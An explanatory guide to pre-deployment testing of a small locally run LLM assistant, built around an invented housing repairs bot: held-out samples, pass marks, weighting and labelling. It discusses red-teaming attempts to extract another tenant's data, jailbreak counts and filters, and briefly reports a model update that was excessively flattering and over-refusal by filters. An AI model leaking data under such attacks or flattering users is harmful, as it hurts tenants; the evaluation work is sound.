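# Testing small and locally run AI systems before deployment with held-out data and adversarial tests

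## What held-out and adversarial tests measure

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its maker sets by training it on a great deal of text. The largest models run in data centres, and customers use them over the internet. Others are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own hardware. The smaller open-weight models fit on a single office computer. A developer who adapts one of these for a job is often the only person who tests it before other people rely on it.

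In a held-out test, the developer runs the system on cases that were set aside while building it and resemble what users will send, then counts the failures. In an adversarial test, often called red teaming, somebody tries to make the system fail. Both tests usually produce a percentage, but only the held-out one estimates how often the system will fail in ordinary use, because adversarial cases are chosen to cause failures.

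### The parts of a build

A housing association, invented for this example, sets up a repairs assistant. Tenants write to it about a boiler that has lost pressure, or ask who pays for a broken window, and it answers from the association's 400 documents. It can also book repair visits. It runs on one workstation and handles 300 conversations a day. Its model has 14 billion parameters, which would take up 28 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. The association uses a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which takes up about 7 gigabytes. This kind of compression, called quantization, is common. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a model with 21 billion parameters, most of them stored at about 4 bits, that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

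The model is one part of the assistant. When a tenant's message arrives, an input filter checks it for content that should not reach the model. A search program then looks through the 400 documents for relevant passages. The serving software combines those passages with the conversation so far and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the model uses them to write a reply. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the reply is a request to book a visit, other software makes the booking and passes the result back. An output filter checks the final text before the tenant sees it. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes much the same structure.

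The build consists of the model file, compression, prompt, documents, tools, filters, serving software and settings. Even the routine parts matter. For example, the serving software has to put the conversation in the format used to train the model, and OpenAI calls this "critical" to getting the best out of its gpt-oss models.

Developers can't rely on published safety scores for a model alone, because the other parts of the system change what the model does by amounts that can't be predicted from the model. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models, first with no documents and then with Wikipedia articles that included the answer. Phi-4-14B, a model the size of the repairs assistant's, answered 10.4% of the questions correctly without the documents and 41.0% with them. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 15.9% to 82.9%. Ranked by the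 share of answers that automated judges marked as unsafe, Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe with them.

Documents can make a model less safe even when they are harmless. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), retrieval raised the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B from 0.3% to 9.2%, and safe documents were sometimes enough to produce an unsafe answer. But the effect is inconsistent. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied articles on the right topic that lacked the answer, three of their five models stayed at roughly their usual rate of unsafe answers or fell below it, and random harmless articles made every model safer. Since adding documents can make a model more or less safe, it makes sense to test the build that tenants will use.

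Testing the parts separately is still useful for finding the causes of failures. IMDA distinguishes "output testing", which checks the application's answers without looking inside it, from "component testing", which checks the parts inside, and points out that a correct answer can hide a fault. For example, the repairs assistant might explain boiler pressure correctly from what the model learned in training, even though its search program fetched a document about fences. The same fault would produce a wrong answer for a tenant who asked about the association's own rules.

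### Development cases and sealed cases

Textbooks divide data into three samples. According to StatLect, an online statistics textbook, the training sample is used to set a model's parameters and the validation sample to choose among several trained models. The test sample is used to judge the chosen model. The textbook chapter *12 Learning Phases* warns that other books use these terms differently.

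For the repairs assistant, the model's maker did the training long ago, but the association's developer still chooses how to word the system prompt, how many passages to retrieve, and how strict to make the filters. The cases the developer looks at while making these choices form the development set, and those left unread until the choices are final form the sealed test set.

The score on the development set will be too high, partly through luck. Say the developer tries ten system prompts on 100 development cases, and all ten would in truth get 80% right in service. On 100 cases, chance alone typically moves a score by about 4 points. If the ten scores moved independently, the best of them would come out at about 86% on average. The developer picks that prompt, quite reasonably, and now believes a number that is 6 points too good. (All ten prompts meet the same cases, so they share some of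 their luck and the real gap would be smaller. It would still flatter the winner.)

Reading the failed cases helps a developer improve the system, but it also makes the score a less reliable measure of how the system handles new questions. For example, a developer might see a wrong answer about an overflow pipe and add a line about overflow pipes to the prompt. That case then passes, but the system may be just as bad as before at similar questions that aren't in the test.

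Google's 2015 post on reusable holdout sets describes the same thing in machine-learning competitions, where a contestant's public score keeps improving while the model's true performance does not. The problem may matter less in practice than that suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This finding is less reassuring for the association, because a Kaggle contestant gets a score back from the public ranking, while a developer with 100 cases reads every failed answer and fixes it.

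If the developer looks at the results on a held-out test set, changes the prompt and runs the same cases again, those cases have become development cases and no longer serve as a held-out test. Information about test cases can also leak in less obvious ways, so *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) recommends private test cases, ideally collected after the model's training ended.

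### Estimating and searching

Let D(x) be the share of tenants' messages that are message x, and f(x) the chance that the build fails on x. The everyday failure rate is the sum of D(x) × f(x) over every message a tenant might send. Nobody knows D or f, but a held-out test estimates the sum by sampling messages in the proportions tenants send them and counting the failures.

A test's estimate of the failure rate depends on how its inputs are chosen. If the developer writes three hundred test questions, the result estimates the failure rate on questions that occur to developers, which are spelled correctly and mention one problem at a time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists test inputs that represent the real ones as one of three conditions for inferring behaviour in service from a test. The other two are that there are enough cases to tell signal from noise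 and that good results carry over to cases outside the test.

An adversarial tester ignores D and looks for any x on which the build fails badly, trying the inputs that seem most likely to cause a failure and trying again when an attempt comes close. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof". One success shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it will.

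Attack success rates can be confusing because they depend on which attacks the testers chose. They also depend on how persistent the testers were, because they commonly give the share of attack goals reached, however many attempts each took. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 tries. They also tested repeated sampling on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. With no attack technique and 50 answers to each request at a very random setting, they got at least one answer that counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 31%, using one answer per request and a different automated judge. Kaur concludes that a harm rate describes the model together with the way of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the assumed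 attacker and the sampling, rather than the model alone.

Suppose the developer of the repairs assistant samples 300 sealed cases and the build fails on 12, or 4%. At 300 conversations a day, the association should expect about a dozen bad ones daily. Whether that is tolerable should be decided before the test, by setting a pass mark. A colleague then attacks the same build, with 30 tries at each of 20 goals, one of which is to get another tenant's address, and reaches 5 of them. This doesn't mean that a quarter of tenants will receive something they should not. It doesn't even show that a quarter of attackers' goals are within reach, since a real attacker who fails 30 times can try 300.

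The held-out test could easily miss the address leak, even if its 4% figure is accurate. Suppose the build always gives the address away when asked in a certain odd way, and that this wording turns up by accident in one conversation in 20,000. A sample of 300 conversations would then have about a 98.5% chance of containing no such case. The association has about 110,000 conversations a year, so it should expect five or six accidental disclosures in that time, and anyone who has worked out the wording could get the address in a single conversation.

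The adversarial test, in turn, can miss errors that affect ordinary users. The colleague will probably never notice that the assistant gives out the wrong weekend emergency number, because no attacker would try to make it do that. Fixes made after an adversarial test can also cause new problems. If the developer tightens the input filter to stop the address attack, the filter may start rejecting messages from tenants who report a smell of gas. Every attack would then fail, but only testing with ordinary tenants' messages would reveal that the filter now blocks legitimate requests, a problem called over-refusal.

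IMDA suggests that an organisation without the resources to build a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a way of grading the answers) can use red teaming instead. This seems fine as advice on finding faults with little money, but red teaming is not a substitute for an estimate, for the reasons above. However, IMDA's idea of red teaming includes simulating ordinary users, and if the simulated messages matched the real ones closely enough, that exercise would be a held-out test.

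### What a hosted service would have added

If the association had rented a model over the internet, the provider would do some of its own checking. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that screen both the user's message and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The system also has detectors for jailbreaks (messages that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse), malicious instructions hidden in documents, answers that the source material does not support, and personal data. Microsoft also monitors for abuse of the service. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. It may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and it can block a single user or, after warnings, cut off a whole organisation.

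Models that run locally, through software such as Ollama, come without this moderation and abuse detection, as *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) points out. The maker also can't repair or recall a copy on the association's workstation, as it can with a model it hosts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI says that some people who use its open-weight models will need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted ones.

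A developer can install such safeguards. For example, OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text according to a policy the developer writes, on infrastructure the developer controls. But the developer is responsible for finding a local filter's mistakes, as with any other part of the system.

By running the model locally, the association mostly gives up a provider's detection of personal data and hidden instructions, and the chance that the provider might notice one user trying the same trick forty times in an evening. Nobody will notice this on the workstation unless the developer builds monitoring for it. Other provider safeguards matter less here, because a wrong answer about who pays for a window breaks no provider's usage policy, and the user blocks that OpenAI describes currently focus on suspicious biology and chemistry, which tenants seldom raise.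 Hosted filters also have gaps. Microsoft says that when its filtering system is down, requests go through unfiltered. The association would have needed its own sealed test and its own attacks whether the model was hosted or local. Running locally has one advantage for testing, since the model file stays the same until the developer replaces it, whereas a provider may update a hosted model after the tests are over.

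## Stating the claim and the pass marks before testing

Nobody can test the statement that the repairs assistant works, because no particular result would prove it false. The developer has to replace it with a claim that names the users, their inputs, the build and the outcomes that count as failures. For example:

> When current tenants write to the repairs page in English, build 1.0 gives an acceptable answer in at least 85% of conversations and fails seriously in fewer than 1%.

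This claim covers whatever tenants type on that page, including questions about rent, which they will ask even if the association doesn't want the assistant to answer them. It doesn't cover tenants who write in Polish, so the association would have to test their messages separately or send them to staff. The claim is about whole conversations, so a conversation fails if it contains even one bad reply.

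*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision that a test will inform, and asking whether the result will settle it alone or go to people who weigh it with other evidence. The paper is about tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but the advice applies here too. The repairs manager will use the developer's results to decide whether the association should open the assistant to all its tenants, so the manager should help to define a failure.

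Lawyers and compliance staff may also need to be involved. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, tested whether language models steer home buyers towards different houses by race. It concludes in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the highest-stakes decisions are about what to measure, since even a well-run test can miss the harms that matter most.

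The association settles on these definitions:

| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Agrees with the association's documents and gives the tenant enough to act on, or correctly refers the tenant to staff | Sends a question about rent to the rent team |
| Ordinary failure | Wrong, incomplete or needlessly refused, costing the tenant time or a little money | Promises a free window repair that the tenant will have to pay for |
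| Serious failure | Could injure someone, delay emergency help or reveal another person's data | Offers a visit next Tuesday to someone who smells gas |

The levels depend on what could happen to the tenant, and a mistake that looks small can be serious. A wrong digit in the emergency number or a polite refusal to discuss gas would delay help.

### Choosing the risks

IMDA's Starter Kit divides testing into three steps. First, the developer identifies the relevant risks and sets pass marks, which IMDA calls thresholds. Second, the developer tests the application's answers (output testing) and then its parts (component testing). Third, the developer compares the results with the thresholds, reads the failures, and decides whether to release the application or fix it and test again.

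IMDA describes two ways to test a component. The developer can run it alone, for example by giving the search program a list of questions and checking which documents it finds. Or the developer can switch it off and see how the whole application's results change, which may reveal problems in how the parts interact.

The Starter Kit covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy (invented or wrong statements), bias in decision making, undesirable content such as hate speech, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. To choose among them, IMDA suggests listing the application's common uses, checking which of the five risks could arise in each, and keeping those that could cause legal, reputational, physical or other harm.

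The repairs assistant has several features that IMDA treats as raising the stakes. It's open to people outside the organisation, some of whom are elderly or unwell, and some of their messages will be about emergencies. It's also connected to a booking system, and nobody checks its replies before tenants read them. Inaccuracy and data leakage are therefore the most pressing risks. Adversarial prompts matter mainly because they could expose data or create false bookings. The assistant doesn't decide who gets a repair, but it might serve some tenants worse than others, so the developer should report results separately for groups such as tenants who write in broken English. Undesirable content is the least pressing of the five risks, but IMDA recommends a few simple tests even for risks that seem minor.

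CREX, a start-up whose software turns hotels' invoices, purchase records and electricity bills into carbon emissions reports, had not assessed its risks systematically before it joined a mentoring programme with guidance from IMDA. According to IMDA's *Team CREX*, the company recognised that its software might invent emission figures, users might try to manipulate reports (for instance, by asking for zero emissions), and one customer might access another's data. It put invented figures first because accurate figures are the main thing it sells.

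CREX is a useful example of choosing risks, but it offers little evidence of whether that choice made the product safer. At the time of the write-up, the company did not formally track hallucinations. It reported faster development and "qualitative improvements", neither of which shows how often the product's figures were wrong. Even so, CREX may have done more than most. Lee Gang, who runs the AI provider ELGO AI, guesses in IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety* (2026) that "maybe one out of ten" providers even asks how to evaluate properly. This is only his impression, and nobody seems to have surveyed providers.

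### What NIST and the law ask for

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. Its main audience is technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Smith's summary, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators write down what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether each benchmark measures their target directly or is only a proxy for it.

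NIST then asks evaluators to design a protocol, the procedure for running the test. The protocol should make results comparable between models and keep the test close to real use. It should also control the resources each model uses, because a model that spends longer reasoning can score higher. If the repairs assistant had two minutes to think about each test question but only five seconds to answer a tenant, the test would measure a different build from the one tenants use.

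The protocol should also prevent cheating, such as a model looking up the answers online. The repairs assistant can't search the internet, but it could still find the answers if somebody saved the answer key among its 400 documents. Evaluators should report the uncertainty in their results and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested.

The draft doesn't cover everything a developer in the association's position needs. Commenters from Princeton University noted that it focuses on measuring capabilities and asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right. Reliability matters here because two tenants with the same leak should get the same advice.

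There is no sign of a final version of NIST's AI 800-2. Public comment on the draft closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST's list of AI announcements in early December shows no final text. The list is weak evidence, because the draft's release can't be identified in it either. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, refers readers to AI 800-2 in its own best-practice document, which doesn't cover how to build one's own tests. NIST's newer draft, AI 200-2, covers that with a four-stage method. Comments on it closed on October 6, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

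All of this guidance is voluntary. For applications of this kind, the EU's AI Act requires testing only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before release, against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. Article 10 requires relevant and sufficiently representative test data, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An assistant that answers repair questions and books visits probably isn't high-risk. It could become high-risk if the association used it to judge who qualifies for public benefits or services.

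Under the Act as passed in 2024, these articles were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as judging eligibility for benefits, the new date would be December 2027 at the latest. Developers whose systems might be covered should check the dates in the current text.

Data protection law is more likely to affect the association. In the EU and the UK, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with security measures that suit the risk. Where appropriate, these include a process for regularly testing whether they work. The law doesn't set a number of test cases or an acceptable failure rate, so the association has to choose its own.

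### The pass marks

The association writes down three pass marks, and the build must meet all of them:

- **Accuracy:** at least 85% of answers are acceptable, judged by the lower end of a 95% interval.
- **Serious failures:** the test shows, with 95% confidence, that serious failures happen in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations.
- **Privacy:** no attack goal that exposes another tenant's data succeeds within 20 tries.

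**Accuracy.** IMDA suggests several comparisons for setting a threshold when no regulation or obvious limit exists, such as an earlier version of the application or the people who do the job now. If the association reviews a sample of its phone staff's answers and finds about 85% acceptable, it could reasonably require the assistant to do at least as well.

A 95% interval is a range around the test score, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. Comparing its lower end with the pass mark makes it unlikely that a build passes by luck alone. The developer should also name the formula in advance. If 267 of 300 answers are acceptable, the lower end is 85.5% by the simplest textbook formula but just under 85% by the Wilson formula, which is usually more accurate for rates near 100%. The association chooses Wilson, so the build needs 268 acceptable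 answers to reach 85%.

Pass marks from other tests are a poor guide for setting this one. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, but its prompts are designed to provoke bad answers, so that figure isn't comparable with the association's 85%.

With 300 sealed cases, the build can meet the mark for serious failures only if it has none in the test. A build that fails seriously in exactly 1% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of meeting that mark.

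At 300 conversations a day, a 1% rate of serious failures would mean three a day, which the association would never accept. It sets the mark at 1% because that is about the lowest rate 300 test cases can rule out. It therefore also requires the developer to fix, before release, any serious failure that anyone finds in any test.

A mark this strict can fail a good build. A build with a true serious failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the mark, would still have about a 26% chance of producing at least one serious failure in 300 cases and so missing the mark. The association can accept that because a delayed release does it little harm compared with one piece of bad advice about gas. An organisation under more pressure to release would do better to collect more cases than to loosen the mark.

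**Privacy.** This mark has to include a number of tries, because an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. The plan should also define a try, such as one fresh conversation of up to ten messages. If tries were independent, an attack that works 1% of the time would have only an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. An attack would have to work on at least about 14% of tries for the test to catch it 95% of the time. Passing therefore means that the testers found no easy way to get the data. If a tester succeeds on the twenty-fifth try, the build has still met the mark, but the developer must fix the fault because leaking another tenant's data is a serious failure.

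The association doesn't combine the three marks into one score, because good results on common questions would then hide serious failures on rare ones. Suppose 5 of the 300 sealed cases mention a smell of gas and the build gets all 5 wrong. Its accuracy falls by less than 2 percentage points, so it could still score 96%. The developer could then recover those points by improving the answers about boiler pressure, which wouldn't help tenants with a gas leak. IMDA makes a similar point about an application that scores 99% but fails dangerously in the remaining 1% of cases. For severe or irreversible harms, it recommends "hard-gates", which are thresholds that no other result can offset.

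Sometimes a result will make a pass mark look wrong. IMDA allows developers to tighten or relax a threshold after the test if they have evidence and document the change, but says that thresholds "should not be quietly changed to achieve a pass". Gekker and colleagues are stricter and want evaluators to agree on thresholds while designing a test instead of debating them during the evaluation. They also recommend thresholds that let experts easily agree on whether a system has crossed them, which would rule out a pass mark such as "answers are generally helpful".

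The stricter rule suits a developer working alone. If the lower end of the interval is 84%, the developer may notice that many of the failures were harmless and argue for a mark of 83%. The argument could be correct, but the developer probably wouldn't have looked for it if the lower end had been 86%. The association could let the repairs manager approve changes to the mark, report the result against the original mark as well, and apply any relaxed mark only to the next test. It can tighten a mark immediately.

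### The build record and retesting

A test result applies to one build, so the developer needs a record precise enough to recreate that build. The record should include a checksum for each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file does. It should also include the user group, because that is part of the claim.

| Item | What to record | What to do after a change |
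|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, source and checksum | Full retest |
| Compression | Method and bits per parameter | Full retest |
| Prompt | Complete text | Full retest |
| Documents | Dated copy of all 400, plus search settings | Retest the affected topics after a correction, everything after a larger change |
| Tools | What each can do and what data it can reach | Full retest, including attacks |
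| Filters | Versions and cut-off scores | Full retest, including ordinary messages |
| Serving software and settings | Version, conversation format, randomness setting and length limits | Full retest |
| User group | Who can use the assistant, in which languages and through which channels | New test cases from the new group |

IMDA recommends running the full test set again after even a small change to the prompt, since fixing one kind of failure may cause another. The developer should also turn off automatic updates to the serving software, because they could change the build without anyone noticing.

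Documents are harder because they change often. Strictly speaking, correcting a single phone number creates a new build, but requiring a full retest each time would discourage the association from correcting its documents. It is better to test the affected topic immediately and run a full test on a schedule. The developer should decide in advance which changes count as small and how many of them trigger a full retest. The answer key also needs updating when the documents change. For example, if the association starts paying for broken windows, the old answer about them will be wrong.

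A new user group can invalidate the result even when the build stays the same. If the association takes over a block of sheltered housing, the new tenants may ask about alarm cords and stairlifts, which hardly appeared in the original test. The 85% claim was about a different mix of messages, so the developer needs to sample new messages.

IMDA advises repeating the tests with the same benchmarks after a significant change. This can show whether the change broke something that used to work. But any cases the developer has read and fixed become development cases, so the association needs unseen cases to claim that the new build meets its pass marks.

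## Collecting and labelling the held-out cases

The ideal test of the association's 85% claim would draw 300 cases at random from a complete list of tenants' future conversations (a sampling frame). That list doesn't exist before release, so the developer has to assemble a substitute from other sources.

Before collecting cases, it helps to note who will write, about what, at what length and in which months. Cases collected in June, for example, will miss the boilers that fail in January and the gutters that overflow in November.

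### Where the cases come from

The association has years of repair tickets, emailed by tenants, that describe real problems in their own words. But tenants wrote these emails to staff, and they may write differently to an AI system. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared messages that customers sent to human agents with messages they sent to chatbots. Based on a language model's ratings, the messages to humans were 14.5% more polite and 5.3% more grammatical, but there was no significant difference in how clear or informative they were. The tickets should therefore be a fair guide to how tenants describe a leak, though slightly too polite and grammatical.

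Archived emails to the repairs team are a worse guide to what tenants will ask about. Most people phone when they smell gas, so the archive has few emails about gas leaks. It also has no emails asking whether the repairs team is a real person, though tenants may ask an AI system that.

**Pilot conversations.** A trial with real users comes closest to real use, and it can reveal behaviour that an archive of old emails would mostly miss. According to the UK Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions in two public pilots of an assistant that answers from government guidance. Some questions were so ambiguous that the assistant gave no answer, and the team later let it ask users what they meant. Some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal records. Users also made 508 attempts to jailbreak the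 assistant, about one for every 52 questions.

The association could invite 50 tenants to try the assistant for two weeks, with staff checking each reply before it goes out. Volunteers will probably be more comfortable with chatbots than the average tenant.

Testers can't simply replay a recorded conversation against a new build, because the tenant's second message responded to the old build's first reply. Someone has to role-play the tenant instead. Staff can do this from a short description of the situation, but they know the association's vocabulary and will write "stopcock" where a tenant would write "the tap thing under the stairs".

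A language model can play the tenant more cheaply than a person can, but it makes the test too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulated users the same 165 customer-service tasks. The assistant under test succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite and volunteered details such as order numbers at the start. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short when it played the customer, compared with 29% of people's. The people were also playing customers, so the 63.6% wasn't measured with real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also found that simulated users are more easily satisfied.

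Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that tests with simulated users overestimated an assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated users were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. Since the association wants separate results for tenants who write in broken English, it should recruit some of those tenants.

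### Generated questions compared with real ones

A language model can also read the 400 documents and write questions and answers about them. Rudd and colleagues call such a set "silver", and reserve "golden" for sets that people have written or checked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests in its developer guidance that Claude can expand a small set of test cases, and advises putting volume ahead of quality.

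Recent evidence suggests that generating more questions won't make them resemble real ones. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw. They generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's pages and collected 322 from a survey of students. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8. One student wrote only "Timetable?" Questions about thesis procedures made up 6.3% of the generated set but 1.2% of the students'. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones.

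The chatbot's search program found the right page among its top five results for 82–90% of the generated questions, depending on its configuration. For the students' questions, the figure was only 53–55%, even after Kucia and Gawlik excluded the half that no single page could answer. Returning the five most requested pages every time would have worked just as well for the students' questions.

Generating more questions wouldn't have closed the gap. A random sample of 165 generated questions covered 93% of the categories in the full set, so the rest mostly added documents rather than new student concerns. The study may exaggerate the difference in length, since people write less in a survey than they might to a chatbot. But Kucia and Gawlik removed duplicate questions, so real traffic is probably even more concentrated on a few subjects.

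Generated questions can still help a developer choose between some settings. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared generated and human questions on four collections of documents. Both kinds gave similar rankings of search settings, such as how many passages to retrieve, but the top-scoring language model often differed. Systems also scored consistently worse on the human questions. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) found a similar gap on two reading tests. The model-written versions were often valid, but models scored higher on them than on the originals.

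Kucia and Gawlik's results are less encouraging, even for search settings. Adding keyword matching to the search raised its score on generated questions from 84.9% to 89.6%, but its score on the students' questions fell from 54.5% to 52.7%, and each search took 1.7 times as long. They call this a reversed ranking, which is too strong for a difference of three questions, but the results on the students' questions give no reason to prefer the slower search.

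The association can use generated questions to check that its search program can find each of the 400 documents. It shouldn't use these questions to choose the model or estimate the failure rate.

Asking a model for "test questions" tends to produce repetitive ones. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on a course for engineers and product managers, recommends listing the ways users' messages vary and writing roughly 20 combinations by hand. For the repairs assistant, one combination might be a leaking tap reported for the second time by an annoyed tenant. A model then produces more combinations and, in a separate step, turns each into a message. The guide warns against relying on the results in high-stakes fields such as emergency response, where generated cases often lack the awkward details of real ones.

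### Sampling within groups and weighting the results

If emergencies make up 2% of conversations, a random sample of 300 will contain about six, too few to show how the assistant handles them. The developer can instead divide the messages into groups, called strata, and draw cases at random within each, taking extra cases from the groups where failures would be worst.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests grouping cases by what the user wants and by difficulty, commonly 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard. This split helps find faults, but real users don't send hard questions in that proportion, so the raw score doesn't estimate how often the system fails in service.

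Weighting corrects this. The developer calculates the acceptable rate in each group, multiplies it by the group's share of real conversations, and adds up the results. Suppose the pilot gives the shares below. The developer draws 300 cases in those proportions, then adds 54 emergencies picked at random from several years of emergency tickets.

| Kind of message | Share of conversations | Cases | Acceptable answers | Share × acceptable rate |
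|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting or booking a repair | 45% | 135 | 126 (93.3%) | 42.0% |
| Who pays, and other rules | 25% | 75 | 66 (88.0%) | 22.0% |
| Chasing an existing repair | 15% | 45 | 39 (86.7%) | 13.0% |
| Other matters for staff | 13% | 39 | 33 (84.6%) | 11.0% |
| Emergencies | 2% | 60 | 42 (70.0%) | 1.4% |
| **All** | 100% | 354 | 306 (86.4%) | **89.4%** |

The estimate for all conversations is 89.4%. The unweighted figure, 86.4%, is too low because emergencies are 17% of the cases but only 2% of conversations.

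The extra cases matter most for serious failures. Say 6 of the 60 emergency answers fail seriously, and no others do. That is 10% of emergencies, or 0.2% of all conversations, which comes to about four a week. The original 300 cases included only six emergencies, and there was a 53% chance (0.9^6) that none of them would reveal the problem. If four of those six answers had been acceptable and none a serious failure, the build would have had exactly the 268 acceptable answers it needed and would have met the mark for serious failures too. (The mark of 268 assumes that every case counts equally, so it applies to the 300 cases and not to all 354.)

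The shares are also estimates. If emergencies are actually 5% of conversations and routine repairs 42%, the overall rate barely changes, to 88.7%, but the rate of serious failures rises to 0.5%.

Weighting only works for cases drawn at random from real messages in their group. If staff write twenty made-up messages about gas leaks, the developer should report those results separately, because nobody knows how common such messages are. Repeated questions should stay in the sample. If a fifth of tenants' messages are about how to repressurise a boiler, about a fifth of the cases should be too.

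### Reading conversations to find kinds of failure

Before writing detailed labelling rules, the developer should read some real conversations from the development set, a step called error analysis. hamel.dev recommends reading at least 30 in full and writing a free-form note on the first thing that went wrong in each, since early mistakes often cause later ones. The developer then groups similar notes into kinds of failure and counts them. A language model should suggest further examples only after those 30 have been read, because its guesses could otherwise shape what the developer notices.

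The notes should cover anything that makes the service worse, even if the model didn't cause it. For the repairs assistant, they might include "gave the office number at 9pm" and "asked for the address twice". The guide's review of an apartment-leasing assistant found problems with conversation flow, handoffs to staff, and rescheduling appointments. A developer working from a generic list of AI risks might not have thought to test any of these.

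The guide suggests reviewing conversations until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure, usually after at least 100. This is a practitioners' rule of thumb, and a failure that affects 1% of conversations has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of not appearing in a sample of 100.

Users' complaints are a quick way to find more failures, but Rudd and colleagues note that feedback leans towards bad experiences, so complaints can't show how common a failure is. They also miss wrong answers that tenants believed.

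*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes reading logs and failed answers as central to the team's improvements. The team avoids fixes aimed at individual questions because the assistant has to cover hundreds of thousands of pages.

### Labelling

A label records what a good response to a case would be, and the labeller should write it before seeing the assistant's answer. For the repairs assistant, each label lists the facts the tenant needs, the document that contains them, and whether the assistant should answer, ask a question, refer the tenant to staff or treat the case as an emergency. Commey also recommends recording where each case came from, so that the developer can later separate real messages from invented ones.

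The labellers need a written set of rules, called a rubric. For example, "refer the tenant to staff if the answer depends on their repair history" is a usable rule, but "refer difficult questions" is too vague. The reading described above is a good source of rules. According to hamel.dev, people's standards change as they see more examples, so the association should settle the rubric using the development cases before anyone labels the sealed ones.

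Two people then label the same cases without consulting each other. Suppose they decide whether the assistant should answer each of 100 messages or refer it to staff:

| | Second labeller: answer | Second labeller: refer |
|---|---|---|
| **First labeller: answer** | 70 | 10 |
| **First labeller: refer** | 6 | 14 |

They agree on 84 cases. But both chose "answer" most of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. The first labeller chose it for 80 cases and the second for 76, which gives an expected chance agreement of 0.80 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.24, or 65.6%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

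κ = (0.84 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.53

Commey notes that evaluators commonly treat a kappa above 0.6 as substantial agreement, and that one below 0.4 suggests an ambiguous rubric. With a kappa of 0.53, the labellers should look at what their 16 disagreements have in common. Perhaps most involve tenants chasing a repair, where one labeller would refer the tenant to staff and the other would give the usual waiting time. The labellers then add a rule to the rubric and relabel the affected cases, and the repairs manager decides any they still disagree on. They should then measure agreement on new cases, because it will be higher on cases they have already discussed. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because both people may remember the same out-of-date policy.

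hamel.dev thinks most small and medium-sized companies should have a single expert do the labelling, to avoid endless debate. This makes sense for the final decision. But one person can apply an unclear rule for weeks without noticing, so it's worth having a second person label at least a sample.

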